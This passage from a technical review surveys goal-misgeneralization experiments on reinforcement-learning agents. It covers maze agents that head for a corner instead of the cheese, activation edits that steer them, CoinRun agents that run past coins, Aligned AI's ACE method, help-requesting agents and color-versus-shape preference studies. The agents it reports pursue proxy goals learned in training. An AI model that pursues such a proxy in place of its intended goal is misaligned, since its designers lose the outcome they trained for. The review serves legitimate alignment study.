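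Predicting the outcome from the three distances produces more than a third fewer errors than always predicting success. The agent's choice therefore depends considerably on the maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the circumstances determine which one it pursues.

The distance between the cheese and the corner has the most effect on whether the agent goes to the cheese. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but, in another maze, won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. An agent that only weighed the reward against the delay would do the opposite.

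Mini and colleagues also claim that the agent responds to its straight-line distance from the cheese, separately from the number of steps needed to reach it. This would be interesting because the mouse can't move through walls. But the evidence is weak. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.886), and dropping the straight-line distance reduces accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Its coefficient is −0.516 in the regression with three distances but +0.523 in one with six, although the paper describes the sign as stable. In the agents of sizes 3 to 15, the coefficient was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one, while the other two coefficients were negative for all thirteen.

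### Channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations per image. They moved the cheese around in a maze and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it, most clearly channel 55.

To test whether the 11 channels that track the cheese affect the agent's moves, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with values from a different maze and let the network finish its calculation. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other location.

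Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese had been elsewhere, and 11% of the time when it had been in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but the 11% suggests they also carry other information about the maze.

A second measure, the change in action probabilities averaged over all the free squares of 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. The team included 11 randomly chosen channels for comparison.

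| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was in a different place. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing them changed the agent's moves more than replacing the other channels. The team suspected it had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the moves. The average also weights every square equally. Most squares offer only one sensible way forward, so a change of direction at the one important fork hardly affects the average.

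### Steering the agent by hand

If the channels carry the cheese's position to the rest of the network, editing them should redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting one activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, at a grid position corresponding to a part of the maze away from the cheese. The agent often went there and ignored the cheese, even though the researchers had changed only one of 32,768 activations and had not retrained the network.

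To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square of a maze in turn, and calculated the probability that the agent would take the direct route. Long routes have lower probabilities than short ones simply because they involve more steps, so they used the geometric mean per step:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $a_i$ is the move that the direct route requires at square $s_i$. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are average probabilities per step, not the probability of reaching the target. On a ten-step route, 0.647 gives about a 1.3% chance of following the direct route without deviating, and 0.695 gives about 2.6%. An agent that hesitates or takes a wrong turn may still reach the target later, so the measure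 is better for comparing edits than for judging how often they succeed.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team didn't find. The CoinRun agent similarly had other ways of detecting saws.

The edits worked best for targets near the route from the starting square to the upper right corner. One researcher estimated off the cuff that the agent could be sent to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%. Mini and colleagues saw the same pattern when they copied activations from other mazes. If the copied cheese position was near the corner, the agent went to it. If it was far away, the agent usually ignored it and headed for the upper right, as it does when real cheese is far from the corner.

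The team also changed all 128 channels at once. They recorded the activations with the agent at its starting square, both with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted it at every step, the agent became much less likely to turn toward the cheese. In many mazes it behaved as it did with no cheese, although in a few it did not. Random changes of similar size made its moves incoherent, so general damage did not explain the effect. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the network already detected the cheese.

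A similar vector for the upper right corner had the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The team could therefore weaken the agent's tendency to seek the cheese but not its tendency to seek the corner, and the second tendency is what makes this a case of goal misgeneralization.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up project, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate a direction, such as up or left. Following these directions leads to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often leads to the upper right when it is elsewhere. Since channels halfway through the network track the cheese across the maze, this suggests that the network still locates distant cheese but that later layers often fail to turn its position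 into a route.

A reader of the forum post asked why the team called channel 55 part of the agent's "motivation" when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner and colleagues replied that the distinction is hard to draw inside a network, where any motivation has to consist of simple calculations, and that different channels seemed to encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The reader's interpretation is simpler for channel 55, because moving its positive activation has much the same effect as moving the cheese. Under either interpretation, information about the cheese reaches the policy and changes the agent's moves.

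### How far the maze agents ignore the cheese

Mini and colleagues left the agents of sizes 1 and 2 out of their comparison because these agents did not pursue cheese outside the upper right 5 by 5 squares. The size 1 agent had trained with the cheese always in the corner, as in the original experiment, so the claim that such an agent ignores the cheese still holds. The study of channels and edits used a different agent and doesn't show whether the size 1 network contains a cheese detector.

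The claim needs qualifying for larger regions. The 2023 results support the earlier finding that location remained a proxy, since every agent with a training region from size 3 to size 15 was less likely to go for cheese far from the corner. But the agent with a region of size 5 still fetched cheese from outside that region. It went for the cheese in most of the mazes where it had a choice, though less often the farther the cheese was from where it had been in training.

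A commenter on the forum post argues that this agent doesn't fit the way researchers often describe training, as selecting a goal that earns the full reward, with inductive biases determining which goal is selected when several do so equally well. The commenter's reason is that going to the upper right region does not by itself earn the reward when the cheese can be on any of several squares. The commenter favors shard theory, the view that training produces several goals, each of which becomes active in situations like those in which it was rewarded.

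The results fit that view, but they don't refute the older description. Heading for the upper right and turning toward nearby cheese earns full reward in training, and the agent's performance inside its training region was nearly perfect. But the agent didn't learn to seek a single destination, which makes it hard to fit to the 2022 definition, which depends on what other reward an agent appears to optimize. For the agent of size 5, that reward changes from maze to maze, and a reward function that covered all of them would have to include the distance between the cheese and the corner.

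## CoinRun repeated, recounted and corrected, 2022–2024

Langosco and colleagues trained all their CoinRun agents with PPO, on a network without memory. In October 2022, in an appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and his colleagues at DeepMind repeated the moved-coin test with a different agent. It learned with V-MPO, another reinforcement learning method, and its network included an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next. They trained it on almost 100 million levels instead of 100,000.

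After training with the coin always at the end, this agent also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. Training on a thousand times more levels made no difference, as expected, since the coin was in the same place in every level. The result also shows that lack of memory isn't the only reason agents leave coins behind. This agent could in principle have kept track of a coin it had passed, although it never needed to during training.

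The DeepMind group then made the coin invisible and tested the agent again. Its average reward was nearly identical. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the calculated baseline from 2022, because the same network played with and without a visible coin, and the reward directly measures how many coins it collected.

### A wider range of coin positions

To vary the training levels, the group placed the coin within a range of horizontal positions, measured as a percentage of the level's length, and let it drop until it landed on something solid. A range starting at 80%, for example, put the coin between the 80% mark and the end. They changed the start of the range in steps of 10%, separately for training and testing. They averaged the results over ten random seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent.

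Agents trained with the coin only at the end of the level did badly once the range of coin positions in testing widened. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also did well when the coin could be anywhere.

The group calls this mild diversity, which is true of the distances but not of how often the coin moved. In the 2022 sweep, an agent in the 2% condition still found the coin at the end of 98 levels out of 100. With a 20% range, the coin is away from the end in most levels. If it is equally likely to be at the 80%, 90% and 100% marks, that is two levels in three. Suppose again that an agent hits 40% of displaced coins by accident. Always running to the end then costs

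$$10 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times (1 - 0.4) = 4$$

points per level, compared with 0.12 points when 2% of levels have a random coin. The incentive to learn about the coin is more than thirty times as strong.

Unlike the sweep over shares, the range experiment tests agents on coin positions absent from their training. An agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of each level still collected coins in the first 80%.

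The Maze agents, by contrast, relied on location until the training region for the cheese was quite large. This is probably because the CoinRun image follows the agent, so a coin a third of the way along looks much like one near the end. A maze agent sees the whole maze, with the corner always in the same part of the image, and can easily learn to look for cheese only there. A CoinRun agent also has to cross the whole level, so it comes near most coins whatever its goal is.

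*Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that designers can't foresee every relevant kind of variation. Regret-based training, a later method, searches for useful levels automatically. *Goal Misgeneralization* also suggests keeping several functions that all fit the training data and asking a person when the functions disagree. However, a system that needs unanimous agreement may be too cautious to be useful.

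### Coins counted on 50,000 levels

Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, tried something close to this suggestion on CoinRun. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained a standard agent on as many levels and for as many steps as in 2022. It collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels where the coin was placed at random. This figure alone does not show that the agent usually goes for the coin.

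Their baseline policy ignores the image and picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It does well, collecting 55.50% of the coins, because it always moves right. Kahn (2023), in the Fortune article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, describes this baseline as an agent performing random actions, but an agent that pressed every button at random would keep turning back.

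With this many levels, chance variation between levels explains only about half a percentage point, so the gap of 3.63 points is real for this particular agent. It still doesn't reveal the agent's goal. To collect a coin, an agent has to get as far as the coin alive and then touch it, so the share of coins it collects is

$$h = P(\text{gets that far}) \times P(\text{touches the coin} \mid \text{gets that far}).$$

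The invented numbers below show how two quite different agents could both reach about 59%.

| Policy | Gets as far as the coin | Touches it once there | Coins collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 74% | 55.5% |
| Better at surviving, indifferent to the coin | 80% | 74% | 59.2% |
| No better at surviving, slightly drawn to the coin | 75% | 79% | 59.3% |

Armstrong and colleagues thought the first explanation plausible, because the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. DeepMind's test with the invisible coin avoids the problem, since the agent's survival skills are the same in both conditions.

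These figures look quite different from the 2022 graph, which plots how often the agent reached the end without the coin. With a coin rate of 59.13%, the remaining 40.87% combines goal failures and capability failures without separating them. The baselines also differ. Armstrong and colleagues report that one of the 2022 paper's authors confirmed this and considered their scoring method reasonable.

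They also watched the agent play. It kept moving to the right past coins, and in one level it jumped up and down against the end wall indefinitely with the coin behind it. The coin was visible, so the agent's lack of memory can't explain why it didn't go back, but its lack of practice at turning around might.

In another level, the coin lay on a ledge with monsters behind it, and the standard agent stayed at the left and never approached the coin. Under the 2022 categories this is a capability failure, but Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the agent's goal. An agent heading for the right-hand end has to get past the monsters, while an agent pursuing the coin can take it and end the episode before they come close. This interpretation is reasonable, but the network may simply stop whenever monsters appear in that arrangement. The two levels are illustrations, and the paper doesn't count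 how often each behavior occurred.

### Two candidate rewards and one human choice

The company's own method is called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first trains on ordinary levels, which provide examples of situations that did and did not earn reward. Each example consists of the last two images and a gray bar that encodes the agent's action. It includes two images because a single image doesn't show how fast the agent is moving.

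The agent then explores 50 levels with moved coins, moving mainly to the right and receiving no reward information. It saves the images from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compares these images with the examples from training and produces two candidate reward functions, $R_0$ and $R_1$. In CoinRun, $R_0$ turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and $R_1$ to getting the coin.

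A person then looks at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the one that shows the intended goal. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of $R_1$ as the reward. The agent can instead maximize the average of the two candidates without a person's choice, which Armstrong and colleagues call the "prudent" version.

| Policy | Coins collected | Points above the baseline |
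|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE without the human choice | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, which is true if improvement is measured in points above the baseline. The share of coins missed fell from 40.87% to 28.30%, a reduction of about three tenths. The comparison does not include an agent trained with the true reward on moved coins, so it is hard to say how many of the remaining coins a good player could have collected.

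The ACE agent also practiced on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent did not. Training another agent for the same 100,000 steps on $R_0$ would show how much the practice alone contributed. The practice probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the ACE agent's behavior changed in the expected way. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin, and in the level with the monsters it went straight to the coin.

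The prudent version's lower score may have a simple cause. If touching the coin ends the episode, an agent that takes the coin first gives up whatever it could have earned at the wall. Suppose the coin is 20 steps from the start, the wall is 60 steps from the start and the way back from the wall to the coin takes 40 steps. With a discount of 0.999, taking the coin at once is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.999^{20} \approx 0.49,$$

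while running to the wall and coming back for the coin is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.999^{60} + \tfrac12 \times 0.999^{100} \approx 0.92.$$

Maximizing the average therefore favors running past the coin first, and an agent that does so may die or get stuck before it returns to the coin. Averaging two goals is cautious only if the agent can still achieve one after pursuing the other.

The ACE result also suggests that the standard agent probably already had much of the skill needed to fetch moved coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training from scratch. Here, the share of coins rose by more than 12 percentage points after 100,000 extra steps, which is 0.05% of the original 200 million.

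### How far the company has disclosed ACE

The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't explain how it derives the two rewards, so other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment from the paper alone. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, founded Aligned AI, which had a financial interest in the result. According to Kahn, the company had applied for a patent and had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million, and Gorman saw uses for ACE in robotics and content moderation.

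*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which Aligned AI partly funded, gave more details two years later. It describes a version of the method that classifies images and text. The CoinRun agent may have used a different version, but the general approach matches the 2023 description.

This version trains two classifiers together. Both have to give the right answers on the labeled examples. On the unlabeled examples, training picks out the cases where the two already disagree most and pushes them further apart. Write $\ell_1(y \mid x)$ for the penalty on the first classifier if the answer for example $x$ is supposed to be $y$, and $\ell_2$ for the same penalty on the second. The part of the objective that concerns unlabeled examples is, apart from weights,

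$$L_T = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in D_{10}} \big[\ell_1(1 \mid x) + \ell_2(0 \mid x)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in D_{01}} \big[\ell_1(0 \mid x) + \ell_2(1 \mid x)\big].$$

$D_{10}$ contains the $k$ examples that the first classifier is most likely to answer with yes (1) and the second with no (0), and $D_{01}$ contains the reverse cases.

In CoinRun, the classifiers would predict whether a situation earns reward. Suppose that for an image of a coin far from the wall, the first classifier predicts a 0.6 chance of reward and the second predicts 0.4. If this image is among the top $k$, training pushes the first prediction toward 1 and the second toward 0. Both classifiers must still predict reward for a coin beside the wall. A small initial difference can therefore grow until one classifier responds to coins and the other to walls.

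The number $k$ depends on a guess about how often the two concepts disagree in the new data, and a poor guess can greatly reduce accuracy. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on photographs in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. On the hardest combination of bird and background, ACE was right 70.9% of the time when the guess was disagreement on at least half of the new images. When the guess was only a tenth, accuracy was 53.9%, hardly better than the 51.1% from ordinary training.

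The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, as long as both do well on the labeled examples. If one had sorted CoinRun images by background color, the person might have had to choose between two wrong goals. A single human choice was enough in 2023 because one of the two candidate goals happened to be the coin.

### An agent that can ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask for help while it played. They trained one PPO agent with the coin at the end of every level and a second with randomly placed coins. The second agent was the expert, standing in for a human supervisor. When the first agent asked for help on a level with a moved coin, the expert chose the first agent's action for that one step. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

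The agent's reward was not reduced when it asked a supervisor for help. Trinh and colleagues argue that the cost of a supervisor's time varies too much between applications to set a single penalty. They measured the demand on the supervisor as the share of steps on which the agent asked for help, and compared methods that asked equally often.

Their first five methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next move. One of them, for example, asks when the probability of the most likely action falls below a threshold, and another uses the entropy of the action probabilities,

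$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is high when the agent has no clear favorite. All five collected more coins than the agent did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and none did significantly better than the others.

However, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. Even with a coin on a platform above it, an agent heading for the end has a clear best move, which is to keep going right. If it gives that move a probability of 0.95, these methods are unlikely to make it ask. The action probabilities reflect how sure the agent is about how to pursue the proxy goal, and it can be sure about this even when the goal is wrong. At the wall, moving right no longer works, and in training the episode would have ended there.

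How often the agent asked for help supports this explanation. The group recorded the agent's uncertainty on ordinary levels and chose thresholds that would make it ask on, for example, 10% of steps. With the same threshold, it also asked on very close to 10% of steps on levels with moved coins. Overall, the agent was about as sure of its moves as in training.

Help at the wall comes late, but it can still work because the expert can lead the agent back to the coin. This probably takes many requests, since each one brings help for only a single step, and once the agent is away from the wall it may again be confident that it should go right. Trinh and colleagues suggest trying longer periods of help in future work.

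They also tried to detect unusual images directly with Deep-SVDD, a method that encloses the representations of training images in the smallest possible sphere and scores a new image by its distance from the center. It hardly improved on the uncertainty methods when applied to the raw images, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better with features from the network's second-to-last layer, but the resulting requests did not coincide with coins appearing in the middle of a level.

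An agent that asked the expert for help at random times did significantly better than the uncertainty methods and about as well as Deep-SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come while the coin is still ahead. If the agent asks on 10% of steps and takes ten steps to approach the coin, the chance that the expert chooses the action on at least one of those steps is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

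### Whether the network registers the coin

Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on levels with moved coins to find out how well an agent could do by following an expert at the right moments. At each step, a controller chose whether to follow the agent or the expert. One controller received the raw image, and the other received only the features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. Both collected far more coins than any other method, and more than the expert did on its own.

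| What the controller sees | Calls the expert with a coin in view | Calls the expert with no coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Features from the agent's network | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The first controller called the expert only when a coin was visible. The second tended to call it near ledges, where coins often lay, so it could collect many coins without detecting any. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, no method that relies on that internal state could recognize a misplaced coin.

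The evidence suggests only that coin information in the second-to-last layer was probably weak or hard to use, since a controller with a strong incentive to find the coin there learned to do without it. Earlier layers may still detect coins, as *Understanding RL Vision* found in the third convolutional layer of another CoinRun agent. Later layers could lose this information because an agent that encounters coins only at the end of a level can choose good moves without it. A request for help based on an earlier layer might then come in time, but Trinh and colleagues did not test this.

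## Color or shape: the Maze choice retested with many agents

In the 2022 Maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out whether this reflects a preference for color. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, later tested agents on many more objects and found that shape usually outweighed color.

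### Lines that vanished from the image

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started with the original code and settings, and their agents also went reliably to the gem. They then noticed that the game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image removed the line completely in about half of them and the gem in about a fifth.

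The agent therefore often had to choose between a gem it could see and a line it couldn't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result relatively weak for this reason. To estimate the effect, suppose that the two objects vanish independently and that an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, choosing evenly if it sees both or neither. Only the gem is visible in $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ of levels, and both or neither are visible in 50%. The agent would reach the gem in

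$$0.40 + \tfrac12 \times 0.50 = 65\%$$

of levels. An agent that always chose the gem when it saw both objects would reach it in 85%. The 2022 figure of 89%, with its margin of error of six points, is close to the second number and far from the first, so missing lines alone don't explain it.

The yellow line must often have been invisible in training too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned to search without seeing the goal, for example by following the left-hand wall. In the original drawings, the gem and the line were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

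### A smaller maze and two measures

Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colors and always used a 5 by 5 maze, in which both shapes stay visible after shrinking. They also removed dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to repeat the experiment hundreds of times.

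They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels, where touching either object ended the episode, and recorded two numbers. One is the share of levels in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent may step on one object by accident while heading for the other, so they measured how often this happens with an invisible object. It happened about 20% of the time, and they therefore treat 80% as full preference. If an agent sets out for the gem in a share $p$ of levels, it reaches the gem first in about

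$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

of them. A score of 50% then means no preference, and 20% means a full preference for the line.

The other number is the average episode length, which indicates skill. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took 96. The average can mislead, because an agent that finishes most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the rest could average 200 steps. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw agents with this pattern.

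### Red, green and blue lines

The first agent trained in the small maze reached the yellow gem before the red line in 81% of levels and took 4 steps on average, according to the researchers' forum post, also titled *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most of these agents still navigated skillfully and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference.

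When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now went to the line, while others still went to the gem. Agent-3016 and Agent-3472, named after their random seeds, were both fully skilled, but the first chose the green line and the second chose the yellow gem. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem, and some lost part of their skill.

A person sees yellow as a single color, but the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. (These color channels are part of the input, unlike the channels inside the maze network that Mini and colleagues edited.)

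| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent has learned to find the yellow line through the green channel alone. On a black background, a red line is invisible to this agent, so it goes to the yellow gem. A green line is as bright as the gem in that channel and has the familiar shape, so the agent goes to the line. The agent therefore seems to follow color in the first test and shape in the second. An agent that uses only the red channel would ignore a green line and choose a red line over the gem. Both agents do equally well in training, where the yellow line is as bright in the red channel as in the green.

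Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for shape comes from an arbitrary choice of color channel. But the channel can't be the whole explanation, because the green line and the yellow gem have the same brightness in the green channel, and an agent that responded only to brightness should favor neither. A strong preference for the green line suggests that shape matters too, at least among objects the agent can detect.

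This account also doesn't explain why far fewer agents chose the red line than the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the game's nine background textures. Their colors are unevenly spread over the three channels, which could make a line stand out more in one channel than in the others. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. The difference also disappeared on gray backgrounds, although more agents lost skill there.

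### What the color channels leave unexplained

If agents rely on different channels, their choices in different tests should be related. For example, an agent that uses the green channel should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this in the agents trained on black backgrounds. Given a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

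In a regression across agents, their preference between the green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$). Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship. Agent-8894, for example, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. It seems to have put shape first and used color to choose between lines.

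Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the goal is visible only in the red channel. They expected no goal misgeneralization. One test offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel and only the line has the familiar shape, yet the agents split about evenly between them. The researchers could not explain this.

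Some agents may have learned to avoid green light as well as to seek red. In other tests, agents trained on the red line reached it first in more than 80% of levels when the alternative was a green or blue line. That is more than a complete preference for the red line should produce, because an agent normally steps on the other object by accident about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have treated green and blue lines as walls. A yellow line contains green, so the same agents might avoid it and go to the red gem instead.

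### Differences that came from the random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three color channels, which gives agents more ways to find the goal. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behavior.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that kept its skill and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were bright in only one channel, but strongly favored purple lines. Two others had no preference between white and yellow lines, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another was highly skilled in every test and had no color preference.

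Chance variation between test levels can't explain the strongest preferences, even though a search through so many results will find some extreme ones. With 1,000 levels per test, that variation is about three percentage points either way. How often agents with such strong preferences arise is much less certain, because one case in 512 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

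Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained 15 copies of one network with different random seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies were almost equally accurate, but differed in how often they matched objects by shape instead of color. A developer who checks only accuracy, or only training reward, would not notice such differences.

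### Preferences across 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young used a wider range of objects. Their goals combined one of three colors (red, blue or black) with one of four shapes (cross, plus, ring or diamond). They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, using the eight red and black combinations, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

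The agents learned with PPO in 8 by 8 mazes. Each square was 16 pixels wide in the agent's image, so no objects disappeared. The tests added a new color, green, and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and an episode ended after 200 steps if the agent reached neither object.

Brown and Young first asked whether an agent's choices were consistent with one another. They gave each object an Elo score, a type of rating used for chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted chance that the agent chooses $A$ is

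$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used those scores to predict the preferred object in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This average covers nearly 300 agents because it also includes agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

Training didn't require this consistency, since most agents had only ever needed to find one object at a time. It doesn't imply elaborate goals, because an agent that always went to the object with the most red in it would also be consistent. The agents also left most objects alone, and their average scores were usually below the score for reaching neither object.

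Brown and Young compared features by averaging the scores of all objects that shared a color or a shape. Shape usually influenced the agents more than color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds.

### Goals that persist through later training

After Brown and Young trained agents on a second goal, features that appeared only in the first goal kept much of their influence. For example, one agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a cross of another color. Afterwards it was still strongly drawn to blue objects and to diamonds, as well as to crosses.

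When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more after the second stage and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more attracted to red, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of such goals could change the final preferences considerably.

This resembles the original problem with the coin and the end wall. An agent that already goes to red things will find the red cross without paying attention to its shape, so training does little to correct it. Brown and Young's training curves show the same effect. An agent's reward usually dropped when the goal changed, but sometimes it didn't, because the agent was already attracted to a feature of the new goal.

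### A small model of how preferences form

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the goals it trained on. They call the method latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's color and shape, and the matrix $S$ determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features. The predicted chance of reaching a lone object is $e^v/(1+e^v)$. The simulation raises this chance for the training goal, with a bonus of weight $\tau$ for keeping the outcome somewhat random, and settles when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If the hidden numbers start at zero, training on a goal $g$ gives any other object $\phi'$ the value

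$$v(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}.$$

An object therefore gains value according to its similarity to the training goal. The diagonal entries of $SS^\top$ measure the strength of each feature. Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value once for all agents, which gave these strengths for the features used in training goals:

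| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The formula, with the fitted numbers, predicts how the agent chooses between color and shape. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has a value of about 0.90 and a red ring about 0.35. If the agent reaches either object, the predicted chance that it chooses the cross is 63%. After training on a red diamond, a red ring has a value of about 0.68 and a blue diamond about 0.60, so the agent is predicted to choose color slightly more often than shape.

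The model also accounts for persistence, because a second training stage changes the hidden numbers only until the new goal is valuable enough, leaving much of what the first stage produced. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has about 0.60 of the required value of 1.43. The second stage therefore has to add only 58% of the value it would need to add from zero, so crosses gain less value.

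Brown and Young measured the gap between predicted and actual choices with KL divergence, where lower is better. Their model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting equal chances and 0.204 for a version that considered only the last goal. A version that ignored the order of the goals scored 0.153. An agent's earlier training matters, but the order of the goals usually adds little to the prediction.

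### Why one study finds color and the other shape

The choice of objects probably explains much of the difference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained most of their agents on a line and tested them against a gem, while Brown and Young averaged over four shapes of very different strength. If Brown and Young had used only diamonds, they might have reported a preference for color. Their average also includes black goals, which match the maze walls in color, so an agent can't find them by color alone and has to rely on shape.

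Color encoding may also contribute. A blue line on a black background does not appear in the red and green channels, which an agent trained on yellow has learned to use. Brown and Young's walls are black, so the open squares must be lighter. If they are white, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, and an agent could recognize the shape in either color. This is an inference from the encoding that neither study tested.

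The studies also used different networks, and earlier work on image classifiers doesn't settle which preference to expect. Brown and Young cite Ritter and colleagues, who found that networks trained on ImageNet favor shape but attributed this partly to the photographs and their labels. The maze agents never trained on photographs. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple shapes against a black background, with color and shape equally useful for the task. All three types of network strongly favored color, with little variation over ten random starts. The researchers attribute this to color being the simpler cue to describe.

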